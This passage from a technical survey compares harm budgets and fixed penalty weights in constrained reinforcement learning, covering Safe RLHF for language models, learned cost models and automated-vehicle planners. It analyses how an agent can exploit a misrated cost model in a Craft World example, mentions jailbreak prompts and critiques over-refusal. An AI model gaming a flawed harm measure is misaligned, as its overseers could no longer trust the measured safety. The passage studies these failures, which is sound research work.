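G_π is the worst safety violation in the rest of the run under the agent's own policy, with later violations discounted. G_μ is the same quantity if μ had taken over at s_t under the same or similar chance events, such as the same road friction. The agent must satisfy

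E[max over t of γ^t H(s_t)] = 0.

This is a limit of zero, though the same quantity could serve as a harm cost under a positive budget.

Suppose braking would still lead to a collision of severity 10. An agent that also crashes at 10 has caused no harm, and one that crashes at 12 has caused 2 units of harm. An agent that swerves and crashes at 4 gets no credit for the improvement. An agent that creates an emergency and then brakes is still counted as causing harm, because the maximum covers every state it visited, including those where braking would still have prevented the collision.

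Vaskov and colleagues also tested two weaker limits based on averages. Averages can miss harm that braking would have avoided. Suppose a road is icy half the time and dry the other half. Braking causes a collision of severity 10 on ice and none on dry road, while a learned policy causes collisions of severity 4 on ice and 6 on dry road. Both average 5, so a limit on the average accepts the learned policy. Its counterfactual harm, however, is 0 on ice and 6 on dry road, an average of 3.

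They trained a simulated rover to drive around a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and a simulated tractor to park a trailer. During training, half of the rover runs and 22% of the tractor runs started where the default policy could not prevent a violation. The table gives the share of test runs in which the vehicle caused counterfactual harm and, among runs with a safe start, the share in which it reached its goal safely.

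| Limit | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Tractor: harm | Tractor: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the default on average over all starts | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| No worse than the default on average from each state visited | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| No counterfactual harm, measured by size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| No counterfactual harm, measured by probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

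Under the loosest limit, the tractor stayed within the limit but still caused harm in almost a quarter of runs, as the icy road example would suggest. None of the policies reached zero harm. Measuring harm by probability worked less well for the tractor because zero harm required braking at exactly full strength, which a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution rarely does. Vaskov and colleagues designed the default policies by hand and tested single vehicles among obstacles. With people nearby, comparing against the default would also require predicting how those people would have reacted to it.

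A simulator can replay the same friction under another policy, but nobody can give a patient surgery and then replay the year with medication. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the share of patients whom a treatment leaves worse off than a reference treatment. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, this harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

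where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the treatment and the reference, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, ρ the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, and Φ the normal distribution function. No data can reveal ρ, because each patient has only one of the two outcomes. Suppose that surgery is better by one point on average and both standard deviations are one point. The harm rate is then about 1% if ρ = 0.9 and 30% if ρ = −0.9. Whether surgery meets a budget of 5% therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. They then multiply the harm rate by a fixed weight and subtract it from the outcome, so they also leave the designer with a weight to choose.

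Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to any pairwise comparison with a default. In their invented example, doctors can leave latent tuberculosis untreated or use strong or weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would. A designer who makes each accepted policy the default for the next could likewise end up with a policy that leaves most people worse off than the first default. These comparisons count how many people are worse off but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always give a consistent ranking. If the six possible outcomes in their example are scored from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility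 of 3.5.

### Averages, episodes and moments

Even with an agreed baseline, d can limit different things. Let C be the total harm cost of one episode.

- An expected limit, like the budgets so far, requires E[C] ≤ d.
- A per-episode limit requires C ≤ d with probability one.
- An anytime limit requires the running total to stay at or below d after every step, with probability one.
- A tail limit requires the average of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%, to be at most d. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a worst share q, it equals the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/q.

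Per-episode and anytime limits are equivalent if the harm counted at each step is never negative. They differ if later actions can subtract from the total, because an agent could then go far over budget partway through an episode and still meet the per-episode limit by the end.

In Craft World, with waiting as the default again, a budget of 20 gives three different agents.

| What may not exceed 20 | How often the agent keeps the key | Average harm | Harm in the worst episode |
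|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all episodes | 2 runs in 15 | 20 | 98 |
| The average of the worst 10% | 1 run in 75 | 9.2 | 98 |
| Every episode | Never | 8 | 8 |

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the best policy under a limit on expected harm can exceed an anytime limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the expected budget to prevent this can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward. They also found that an anytime limit never requires the agent to choose at random, so the objection to randomized policies doesn't apply to it.

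The stricter limit makes the best policy harder to find, however. The problem is NP-hard even with a single state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for cases where harm is recorded with few digits or where the agent may go slightly over budget.

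The highest achievable reward can also jump when the budget changes slightly. In Craft World, it drops by eight points when a per-episode budget falls below 8, and the same drop occurs for an agent that is not allowed to randomize. The shadow price is undefined at such a jump.

McMahan and Zhu point out that if the episode simply ends when the agent exceeds its budget, the agent can still benefit from unsafe actions because it keeps the reward it has already earned.

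### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent under a per-episode limit needs to know how much harm it has already done. Otherwise it must either behave as if its budget were almost gone or risk going over. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. Without discounting, it follows

z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

While z is at least zero, the agent receives its ordinary task reward. Once z is negative, it receives −n at every step, where n is a large number. Any standard algorithm can then train the agent without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues proved that if n is infinite, any solution of finite cost keeps to the budget with probability one.

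With a finite n, the guarantee is only approximate, and the designer again has to choose a penalty. In a task where the agent balances a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent, it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. A policy they trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to the limit in tests at 40 and 80, so a designer may be able to change d without retraining.

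In the comparison with PID control, a simulated car had to reach a goal beside a fixed unsafe zone and incurred a cost for every step inside the zone. All the learning methods below build on TRPO.

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Learned multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
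| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Tail limit on the worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sootla and colleagues do not state the budget for the car. They write that they set budgets at the average cost of TRPO with no limit, and they give 20 for a simpler robot, so the car's budget was probably about 20. If so, every method met it on average, including the one with no limit. The PID multiplier kept the average well below 20, which would satisfy a limit on expected cost, but the cost was at least 83 in one episode out of a hundred.

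The figures for Sauté don't show safety with probability one either. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the mean of 0.22 must come from at most 1% of episodes. Those episodes had an average cost of at least 22, so some must have exceeded a budget of 20. However, the figures come from training, and Sootla and colleagues say Sauté doesn't address violations during training. They also tuned Sauté for this task and left the ordinary multiplier and CPO at their default settings. They kept the zone in one place because randomly placed hazards could have made some episodes impossible to complete within the limit.

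### One pool or a budget for each person

Sauté handles only one limit so far, but a robot on a pavement may harm several people. Suppose it passes two bystanders, Carol and Dan, and would cause each of them 10 units of harm if it ignored them. The robot gives up one point of task reward for each unit of harm it avoids causing Carol. Dan uses a wheelchair and needs the whole width of the pavement, so the robot gives up three points per unit to avoid harming him.

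With one pooled budget of 10, the robot gives up 10 points to spare Carol completely and does Dan the full 10 units of harm. If each of them has a budget of 5, the robot does 5 units of harm to each, giving up 5 points to limit Carol's harm and 15 to limit Dan's. Total harm is 10 in both cases, but the pooled budget puts all of it on Dan because the robot would lose more points by sparing him. A fixed weight of 2 on everyone's harm would also spare Carol and put all the harm on Dan.

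Individual budgets need one multiplier per person:

L = J_R − Σ λ_i(J_{C,i} − d_i).

Here the multipliers are 1 for Carol and 3 for Dan. Someone who thinks a unit of harm matters equally whoever suffers it could object that the robot now gives up three times as many points to spare Dan a unit as to spare Carol one. The pool gives equal weight to equal harms, while the individual budgets give both people the same maximum harm. A designer can't have both unless sparing a unit of harm takes the same number of points for everyone. Tightening the pool to 5 would also bring Dan's harm down to 5, but the robot would give up 25 points because it would still spare Carol completely.

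*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a software successor to Safety Gym, defines tasks with any number of costs, each with its own threshold. In its multi-agent tasks, each agent has thresholds for the costs of its own actions. A budget for each bystander would instead limit the harm done to each person. A robot that passes thousands of strangers can't learn a multiplier for each, so its designer would have to set budgets for groups. The harm could still fall on one person within a group.

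Pooling raises a further problem if benefits count. Let b_i be person i's baseline welfare and u_i their actual welfare. The designer can measure harm as

max(0, Σ(b_i − u_i)) or Σ max(0, b_i − u_i).

If Carol gains 50 and Dan loses 50, harm is 0 by the first formula and 50 by the second. Li and colleagues introduce their method with an example of four patients and two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the results are worse than they would have been with medication. Choosing surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

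Offsetting is easier to defend when nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. A patient with an equal chance of being any of the four might reasonably prefer the policy with the higher average. Dan has no chance of ending up in Carol's place, because he loses every time the robot passes. However, a budget that never lets benefits offset harm could stop a robot from saving an hour for each of a thousand people because it would delay one person by a minute.

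### Long episodes and many deployments

Many algorithms discount future harm as they discount future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7% of its size. A discounted budget of 1 therefore allows about 150 units of harm at step 500. Discounting may suit a task that could end at any moment, but a pedestrian the robot hits late in its round is hurt just as badly as one it hits early. Sootla and colleagues did not discount harm for Sauté in their experiments.

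Averaging over time can hide harm too. If a limit applies to the average harm per step over an endless run, any finite total amount of harm averages to zero.

The total harm a budget allows depends on the number of episodes as much as on their length. A budget of 0.001 serious harms per episode allows 1,000 over a million episodes. A designer who wants at most one has to set d to 0.000001. A company that doubles its fleet without changing d doubles the harm that the budget allows. Budgets that protect individual people have the same weakness, because someone who passes ten robots a day may suffer ten times the harm that each robot's budget permits.

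Such small budgets are hard to check. If an agent causes serious harm once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 500 episodes will find no serious harm about 61% of the time. Sootla and colleagues used 500 test episodes in most of their experiments, 100 for each of five training runs, and described policies as safe with probability one when none of the episodes exceeded the limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a single harm, and to be equally confident that it is below one in a million, about three million.

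### Harm costs learned from feedback

All these limits require a harm cost that somebody can write down. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, instead learn the cost from an evaluator who watches recordings of the agent. The evaluator labels each segment of a recording as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A neural network then learns to classify single moments, and each moment classified as unsafe has a cost of 1, whether the harm is a bump or a broken leg.

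The network classifies a safe moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, an action could look dangerous only because it usually comes just before an accident. These errors make the learned cost too high, so an agent that stays within its budget on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. This guarantee holds only if the feedback covers every state. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the network is prone to errors in unfamiliar states, and the agent keeps reaching new ones as its behaviour changes. They therefore ask for labels whenever a recording contains enough new states.

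In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, their agents came within about 80% of the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. In a car navigation task with a limit of 40, their agent's average cost was 41.25, compared with 41.67 for the agent that knew the true cost. They also trained a four-legged robot on a cost learned with a simple point robot. At the same limit, its cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 for a four-legged robot trained on the true cost. This supports the hope of Ray and colleagues that harm costs carry over between tasks more easily than rewards, at least between two robots doing the same task.

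The evaluator in all these experiments was a program that knew the true cost. Human evaluators make mistakes and disagree about what is unsafe. In several tasks they would also have to label every step, because longer segments were too coarse.

Chirra and colleagues loosened the limit to correct for overestimated harm, and the agent's performance improved. But the budget remains reliable only if the designer loosens it by no more than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

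Rating harmful behaviour as safe is the more dangerous error because training reinforces it. The agent is trained to get high reward with low measured harm, so it avoids behaviour that the network wrongly rates as harmful and repeats behaviour that the network wrongly rates as safe. Suppose the network in Craft World has learned that leaving with the key is unsafe, and the agent discovers that it can drop the key on its way out, without taking an extra step, in a corner that the other agent never visits. If the network rates this as safe, measured harm and the multiplier both fall to zero, while the other agent still loses 98 points. Lowering the budget doesn't help, since the agent already meets a budget of 0. A request for new labels might reveal the error, but the method groups similar states together when it checks for new states, and a key in the wrong corner may look much like a key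 in its proper place.

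## Harm limits in language models and automated vehicles

A language model that answers every question as helpfully as it can will also help someone who asks how to hurt another person. Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and a whole response is one action, so an episode lasts one step.

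### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated harm from helpfulness in this process and put a limit on harm. They started with a small open model, Alpaca-7B, and had crowdworkers judge its responses. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, theft, self-harm and animal abuse. The crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

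The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the other labels trained a cost model C. For a pair in which response y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary.

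Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a harm score of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead and enforced that limit with a learned multiplier. They set the budget at 0 in the first of three training rounds and at −3 in the other two. The lower budget adds a safety margin, but its protection depends on how widely the scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3, about 2% of responses are harmful when the standard deviation is 1.5, and 16% when it is 3.

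Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. Crowdworkers judged that the share of harmful responses to a set of evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. They also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Some of the evaluation prompts came from public datasets that Dai and colleagues had kept out of training. But the crowdworkers came from the same team that had labelled the training data, so other people might find a different rate.

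Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight on the learned cost, trying 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the results. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier.

Theory does not predict this last result. If training always found the best policy, the budgeted model would lie on the same return-cost frontier as the fixed-weight models, and no model on that frontier would be worse than another on both return and cost. The budgeted model may have done better because its weight changed during training, because the experiment left out a good fixed weight, or because GPT-4 judged by different standards from the learned models.

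### Computing the weight before training

Language models differ from the Craft World agent in one important way. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model before this training. For a fixed weight λ on harm, the best policy is then

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β),

where x is the prompt and y the response. Each λ has only one best policy, so the ties that made a fixed weight fail in Craft World disappear.

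Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer half the time and otherwise refuses. The harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a refusal has 0 for both, and β = 1. After training, the odds of a harmful answer are e^(1−λ). A budget of 0.1 requires odds of 1 to 9, so λ = 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2. A model trained with that fixed weight gives the harmful answer exactly 10% of the time.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this property. The method first finds λ by minimising the dual function, which the formula above turns into

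g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_(y∼π_ref) exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd.

The inner average is over responses from the reference model, so an engineer can estimate it from samples without training anything. The second stage is ordinary alignment with λ fixed. The two-stage procedure avoids the oscillating loop.

The method is sensitive to errors in λ when β is small. In the example, setting λ too low by 0.1 raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to 11% if β = 1, but to 23% if β = 0.1. The paper acknowledges that reward and safety models are imperfect in practice and leaves robustness to their errors for future work.

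Other researchers still adjust the multiplier during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2 and then updates the multiplier for only 20 steps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the optimistic updates that Moskovitz and colleagues used against oscillation. The method learns multipliers for the constrained objectives, but the designer chooses fixed weights for the others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

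### The case for a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning the multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over training. It instead uses a fixed λ and penalises only harm above the budget, which is the same objective that a capped multiplier produces. The designer must therefore choose both a budget and a weight.

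Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess over the budget is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that average reward is never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large. With rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. Pandit and colleagues say that in practice they use a moderate weight and do not use R_max, so the theorem gives only a loose guarantee for their own models.

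Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed weight of 30 with a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10. With the varying multiplier, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, were still unsafe. With the fixed weight, every response met the safety threshold, but many became much less helpful. Since 30 is at least three times the other weights, the experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the weight from the effect of raising it. Pandit and colleagues concede that the right weight, λ, depends on the task and that they chose theirs by trying several values.

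They also replaced the cost model with one, trained on 2,500 labelled examples, that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. They argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, it gave an unsafe rating to a response telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF language model on 1,000 prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the language model's responses as safe. The new cost model rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed about 714 of those, so the original cost model greatly overestimated harm on these prompts. But the experts also judged at least 72 responses unsafe, or more than 7%, compared with 2.45% on the different prompts used in the original evaluation. This suggests that the low rate does not carry over to every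 set of prompts, although Pandit and colleagues had a rival method to promote.

The gap was wider on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, where the new cost model classed 98 of the Safe RLHF model's responses as unsafe and 14 of the fixed-penalty model's. That cost model had also helped to train the fixed-penalty model. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, they preferred the fixed-penalty model for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. Because both the cost model and the penalty had changed, these results don't show which change helped, and Pandit and colleagues leave that question for later work.

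### A test that can reject the model

None of these methods checks the finished model before release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final test. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost for the reserved prompts,

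mean + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within budget, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the engineer may go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the budget is 0, the average test cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.004, so the model fails even though its measured average is within budget. With 2,000 responses and the same average, the bound is −0.026 and the model passes.

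Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probability of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a limit the user chooses. They report that it usually produced safe models when they applied it to three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee that a model stays within its harm budget extends to unseen prompts, as long as they resemble the test prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares such high-confidence guarantees with guarantees about expected harm and finds neither always better, since the first are more cautious and the second allow occasional violations.

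However, "unsafe" here means that the average learned cost is over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons and leave out the two terms that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. Unless something else sets the zero point, a limit of zero does not separate safe responses from harmful ones, and a model can pass the test without being safe in the ordinary sense.

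Many papers also rely on cost models from the Safe RLHF project to measure harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* scores its models with one of these cost models on the project's test prompts. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another as its training signal. If these cost models miss the same kinds of harm, a method can meet its budget in several papers while still producing responses that people would find harmful.

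### Harm to the user and harm to others

In Craft World, the harm cost was what the other agent lost. A language model's cost model instead scores the text of a response. Instructions for a burglary get the same score whether or not a reader uses them, and nobody measures any resulting harm to the householder.

The 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF also involve different victims. Self-harm mainly affects the user, theft and terrorism affect other people, and misinformation can affect both, but all the categories go into one score with one budget. If the limit on average cost is −3, a cooking answer with a cost of −9 can offset an answer with a cost of 3 that helps a stalker find his victim, even though the victim gains nothing from the cooking answer.

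Refusals can also harm users, but they count as lost helpfulness rather than harm. Pandit and colleagues label any response that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever reason the user gives for asking. The model would then refuse to tell a nurse about lethal doses in order to protect strangers, and any harm to her from the refusal wouldn't count toward the harm budget.

### A vehicle planner with a maximum acceptable risk

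The difference between users and third parties is easier to see with automated vehicles, because passengers and pedestrians face separate physical risks. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that combines a limit on risk with fixed weights. The planner doesn't use reinforcement learning and has no multiplier to learn. At each time step, it generates many possible paths, compares them and follows the best one until the next step.

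For each path and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that is hit. It distinguishes between people inside vehicles and unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, but does not account for age or gender.

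A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option. Among the acceptable paths, the planner minimises a weighted sum that includes travel time, comfort and risk. The risk part has four principles:

- reduce the average risk to everyone,
- reduce differences in risk between people,
- reduce the worst possible injury, however unlikely,
- give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, without ignoring it.

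Suppose the car is behind a cyclist. Overtaking closely gives the car a risk of 0.001 and the cyclist a risk of 0.009, while swinging wide towards oncoming traffic gives each of them 0.006. The close pass has the lower average risk, 0.005 against 0.006. But if the difference between the two risks has the same weight as the average, the close pass scores 0.013 and the wide one 0.006, so the planner chooses the wide pass. A maximum of 0.007 on each party's risk would rule out the close pass whatever the weights. A maximum of 0.005 would rule out both, and the car would stay behind the cyclist.

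Because this limit applies to each plan separately, careful driving in the morning can't offset dangerous driving in the afternoon, as it could under a limit on average harm. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner picks the path that scores best on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared their ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. For each group of road users, they examined the 100 highest risks. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others were significantly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. These unprotected road users still faced more risk than the car did.

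The simulated accidents provide weaker evidence. Total harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed routes and didn't react to the car, so the evaluation left out the principle about people who created the danger.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tests a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view, and finds that the risk to others generally differs from the risk to the automated vehicle. This supports measuring third-party risk directly, because a limit on the vehicle's own risk can't replace a limit on harm to people outside it.

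### A robot following one person through a crowd

*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning to train a robot to stay close to one chosen person while moving among other pedestrians. The robot incurs separate costs for intruding on pedestrians, coming too close to obstacles and following badly. The pedestrian and obstacle costs have upper limits, while the cost for following badly has to stay at a target level.

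The person the robot follows is the user, and the other pedestrians are third parties. If one score covered both, the robot could make up for pushing through a crowd by keeping perfect pace with the user. Separate limits prevent that trade, as long as the robot meets them. But the other pedestrians all share one limit, as Carol and Dan do under the pooled budget.

### Where the limits came from

| Work | What the limit applies to | Value | Basis for the value |
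|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average learned cost of responses | 0, then −3 twice | Zero separates safe from harmful labels; no reason given for −3 |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* | Average cost of responses | 1.495 | A good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost, with a margin for chance | 0 or below | The user's choice |
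| Geisslinger and colleagues | Risk of each planned path | None recommended | Left to agreement in society |
| *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* | Intrusion on pedestrians and obstacles, and quality of following | Set separately for each | Tolerable intrusion and desired following distance |

The threshold of 1.495 came from comparing the results of several thresholds, which is how a designer would choose a fixed weight. If it is on the same scale as the Safe RLHF cost, it is on the harmful side of zero.

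*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), a companion study from the same university as the planner, gives the fullest justification for a specific limit. It weighs risks against benefits, as is done in drug approval, and estimates an acceptable risk by comparing automated vehicles with other forms of transport. It also accounts for psychological effects on whether people will accept such vehicles. In another 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits could reduce the risks the planner took.

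Even a well-founded limit depends on which measure of harm it applies to. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks the same vehicle paths by expected harm, worst-case harm and measures of rare severe harm, and finds that no path is best under all of them. One choice of measure is equivalent to allowing a collision probability of at most 0.001. Regulators can compare that figure with the record of human drivers, and the public can debate whether it is low enough. An average cost of −3, by contrast, has meaning only within the cost model that produced it, and that meaning may change when engineers retrain the model.

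## Is a budget easier to justify than a weight?

Suppose a city council asks the operator of a delivery robot how careful the robot is around pedestrians. An operator who used a fixed weight can answer that the robot gives up a certain number of seconds of delivery time for each unit of harm it avoids. With a budget, the operator can answer that the robot bumps into somebody on at most one trip in a thousand. The council will probably find the second answer easier to understand, but it won't learn from that answer how much effort the robot makes to avoid the next collision.

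### What a stated limit offers

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that when a deep learning system has a requirement that nobody may trade away, its developers should state it as a constraint instead of adding it to the objective with a fixed coefficient. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, so anyone who knows what a collision is can understand a limit on collisions. A coefficient only sets the importance of one quantity relative to another, and its effect depends on the scale of both.

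In Craft World, a weight of 0.02 on harm makes the agent return the key, because the agent switches behaviour at a weight of 1/90. If an engineer multiplies the task reward by ten and keeps the harm cost the same, the agent switches at 1/9. With a weight of 0.02, it then leaves with the key, and harm rises from 8 to 98. A budget of 20 produces the same behaviour before and after the change, and only the multiplier changes, from 1/90 to 1/9. The engineer could also multiply the weight by ten, but reward functions often change in ways that allow no simple conversion, such as when someone adds a bonus for speed.

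Spoor and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the gradients of reward and harm so that the two count equally at a weight of 1. This makes weights easier to compare between tasks. However, such a weight is no longer measured in points of reward per unit of harm, so nobody could defend it as a rate of exchange between the two.

A limit is also a true or false claim about the finished system, so other people can check it, report it or argue that it should be lower. Developers who want to loosen it have to change a visible number. Ramirez and colleagues worry that developers can lower a coefficient and call it hyperparameter tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to treat two groups equally, but its developers allow a small gap between them to improve accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

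A developer who prefers a weight could also publish a target for harm and promise to retrain the agent if it exceeds that target. The developer would be just as accountable, but the target would then be a budget that the developer enforces by hand.

### Searching for the number

Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard the two methods are to tune. They trained a small classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, both as fixed penalty coefficients and as step sizes for a learned multiplier.

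With 15 of the 20 step sizes, the classifier ended at the target probability of 70% and had an accuracy of 84%. None of the coefficients produced that probability. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more, with an accuracy of at most 74%.

This comparison somewhat overstates the multiplier's advantage. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search may well find a coefficient that works. The six largest coefficients also met the requirement, but with lower accuracy. And the task is a toy classification problem, not reinforcement learning. Still, a step size is likely to be easier to choose than a coefficient, because a poor step size makes training solve the intended problem badly, whereas a poor coefficient changes the problem.

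In another of their examples, no fixed weight works. The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes the loss, cos x, as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best choice is π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. If a fixed weight on sin x replaces the limit, the best choice is always at one end of the range. Weights below 1 give π/2, which breaks the limit, and weights above 1 give 0, which leaves all of the limit unused.

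The example is a weaker objection to weights in reinforcement learning, where a limit usually applies to an average. An agent that picks each end half the time has an average sin x of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.87 at π/6. So a budget on the average wouldn't lead to π/6 either. The example matters for agents that have to behave the same way every time.

Suitable weights become much harder to find when there are several requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, many of the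 weights worked. When they added the lava, only two of the 49 combinations met both requirements and still did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

Roy and colleagues prefer to write each requirement as a frequency. The cost is 1 whenever an event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the limit is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer can interpret before any training. Such a harm budget might let a robot block the pavement at most 1% of the time. It would count blocking a jogger and blocking an ambulance crew as the same event, unless the designer gave each its own limit.

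When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the character learned to meet them all but no longer made progress towards its goal. They solved this by adding another limit, requiring the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and by letting the multiplier for that limit raise the weight on the task reward. The designer then had to choose a required success rate instead of searching for weights.

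### Every binding limit implies a price

A designer who sets a harm budget still has to trade harm against task reward. Whenever the budget binds, the agent gives up some reward to avoid the last unit of harm. The amount it gives up is the shadow price, and someone could reasonably ask the designer to defend it.

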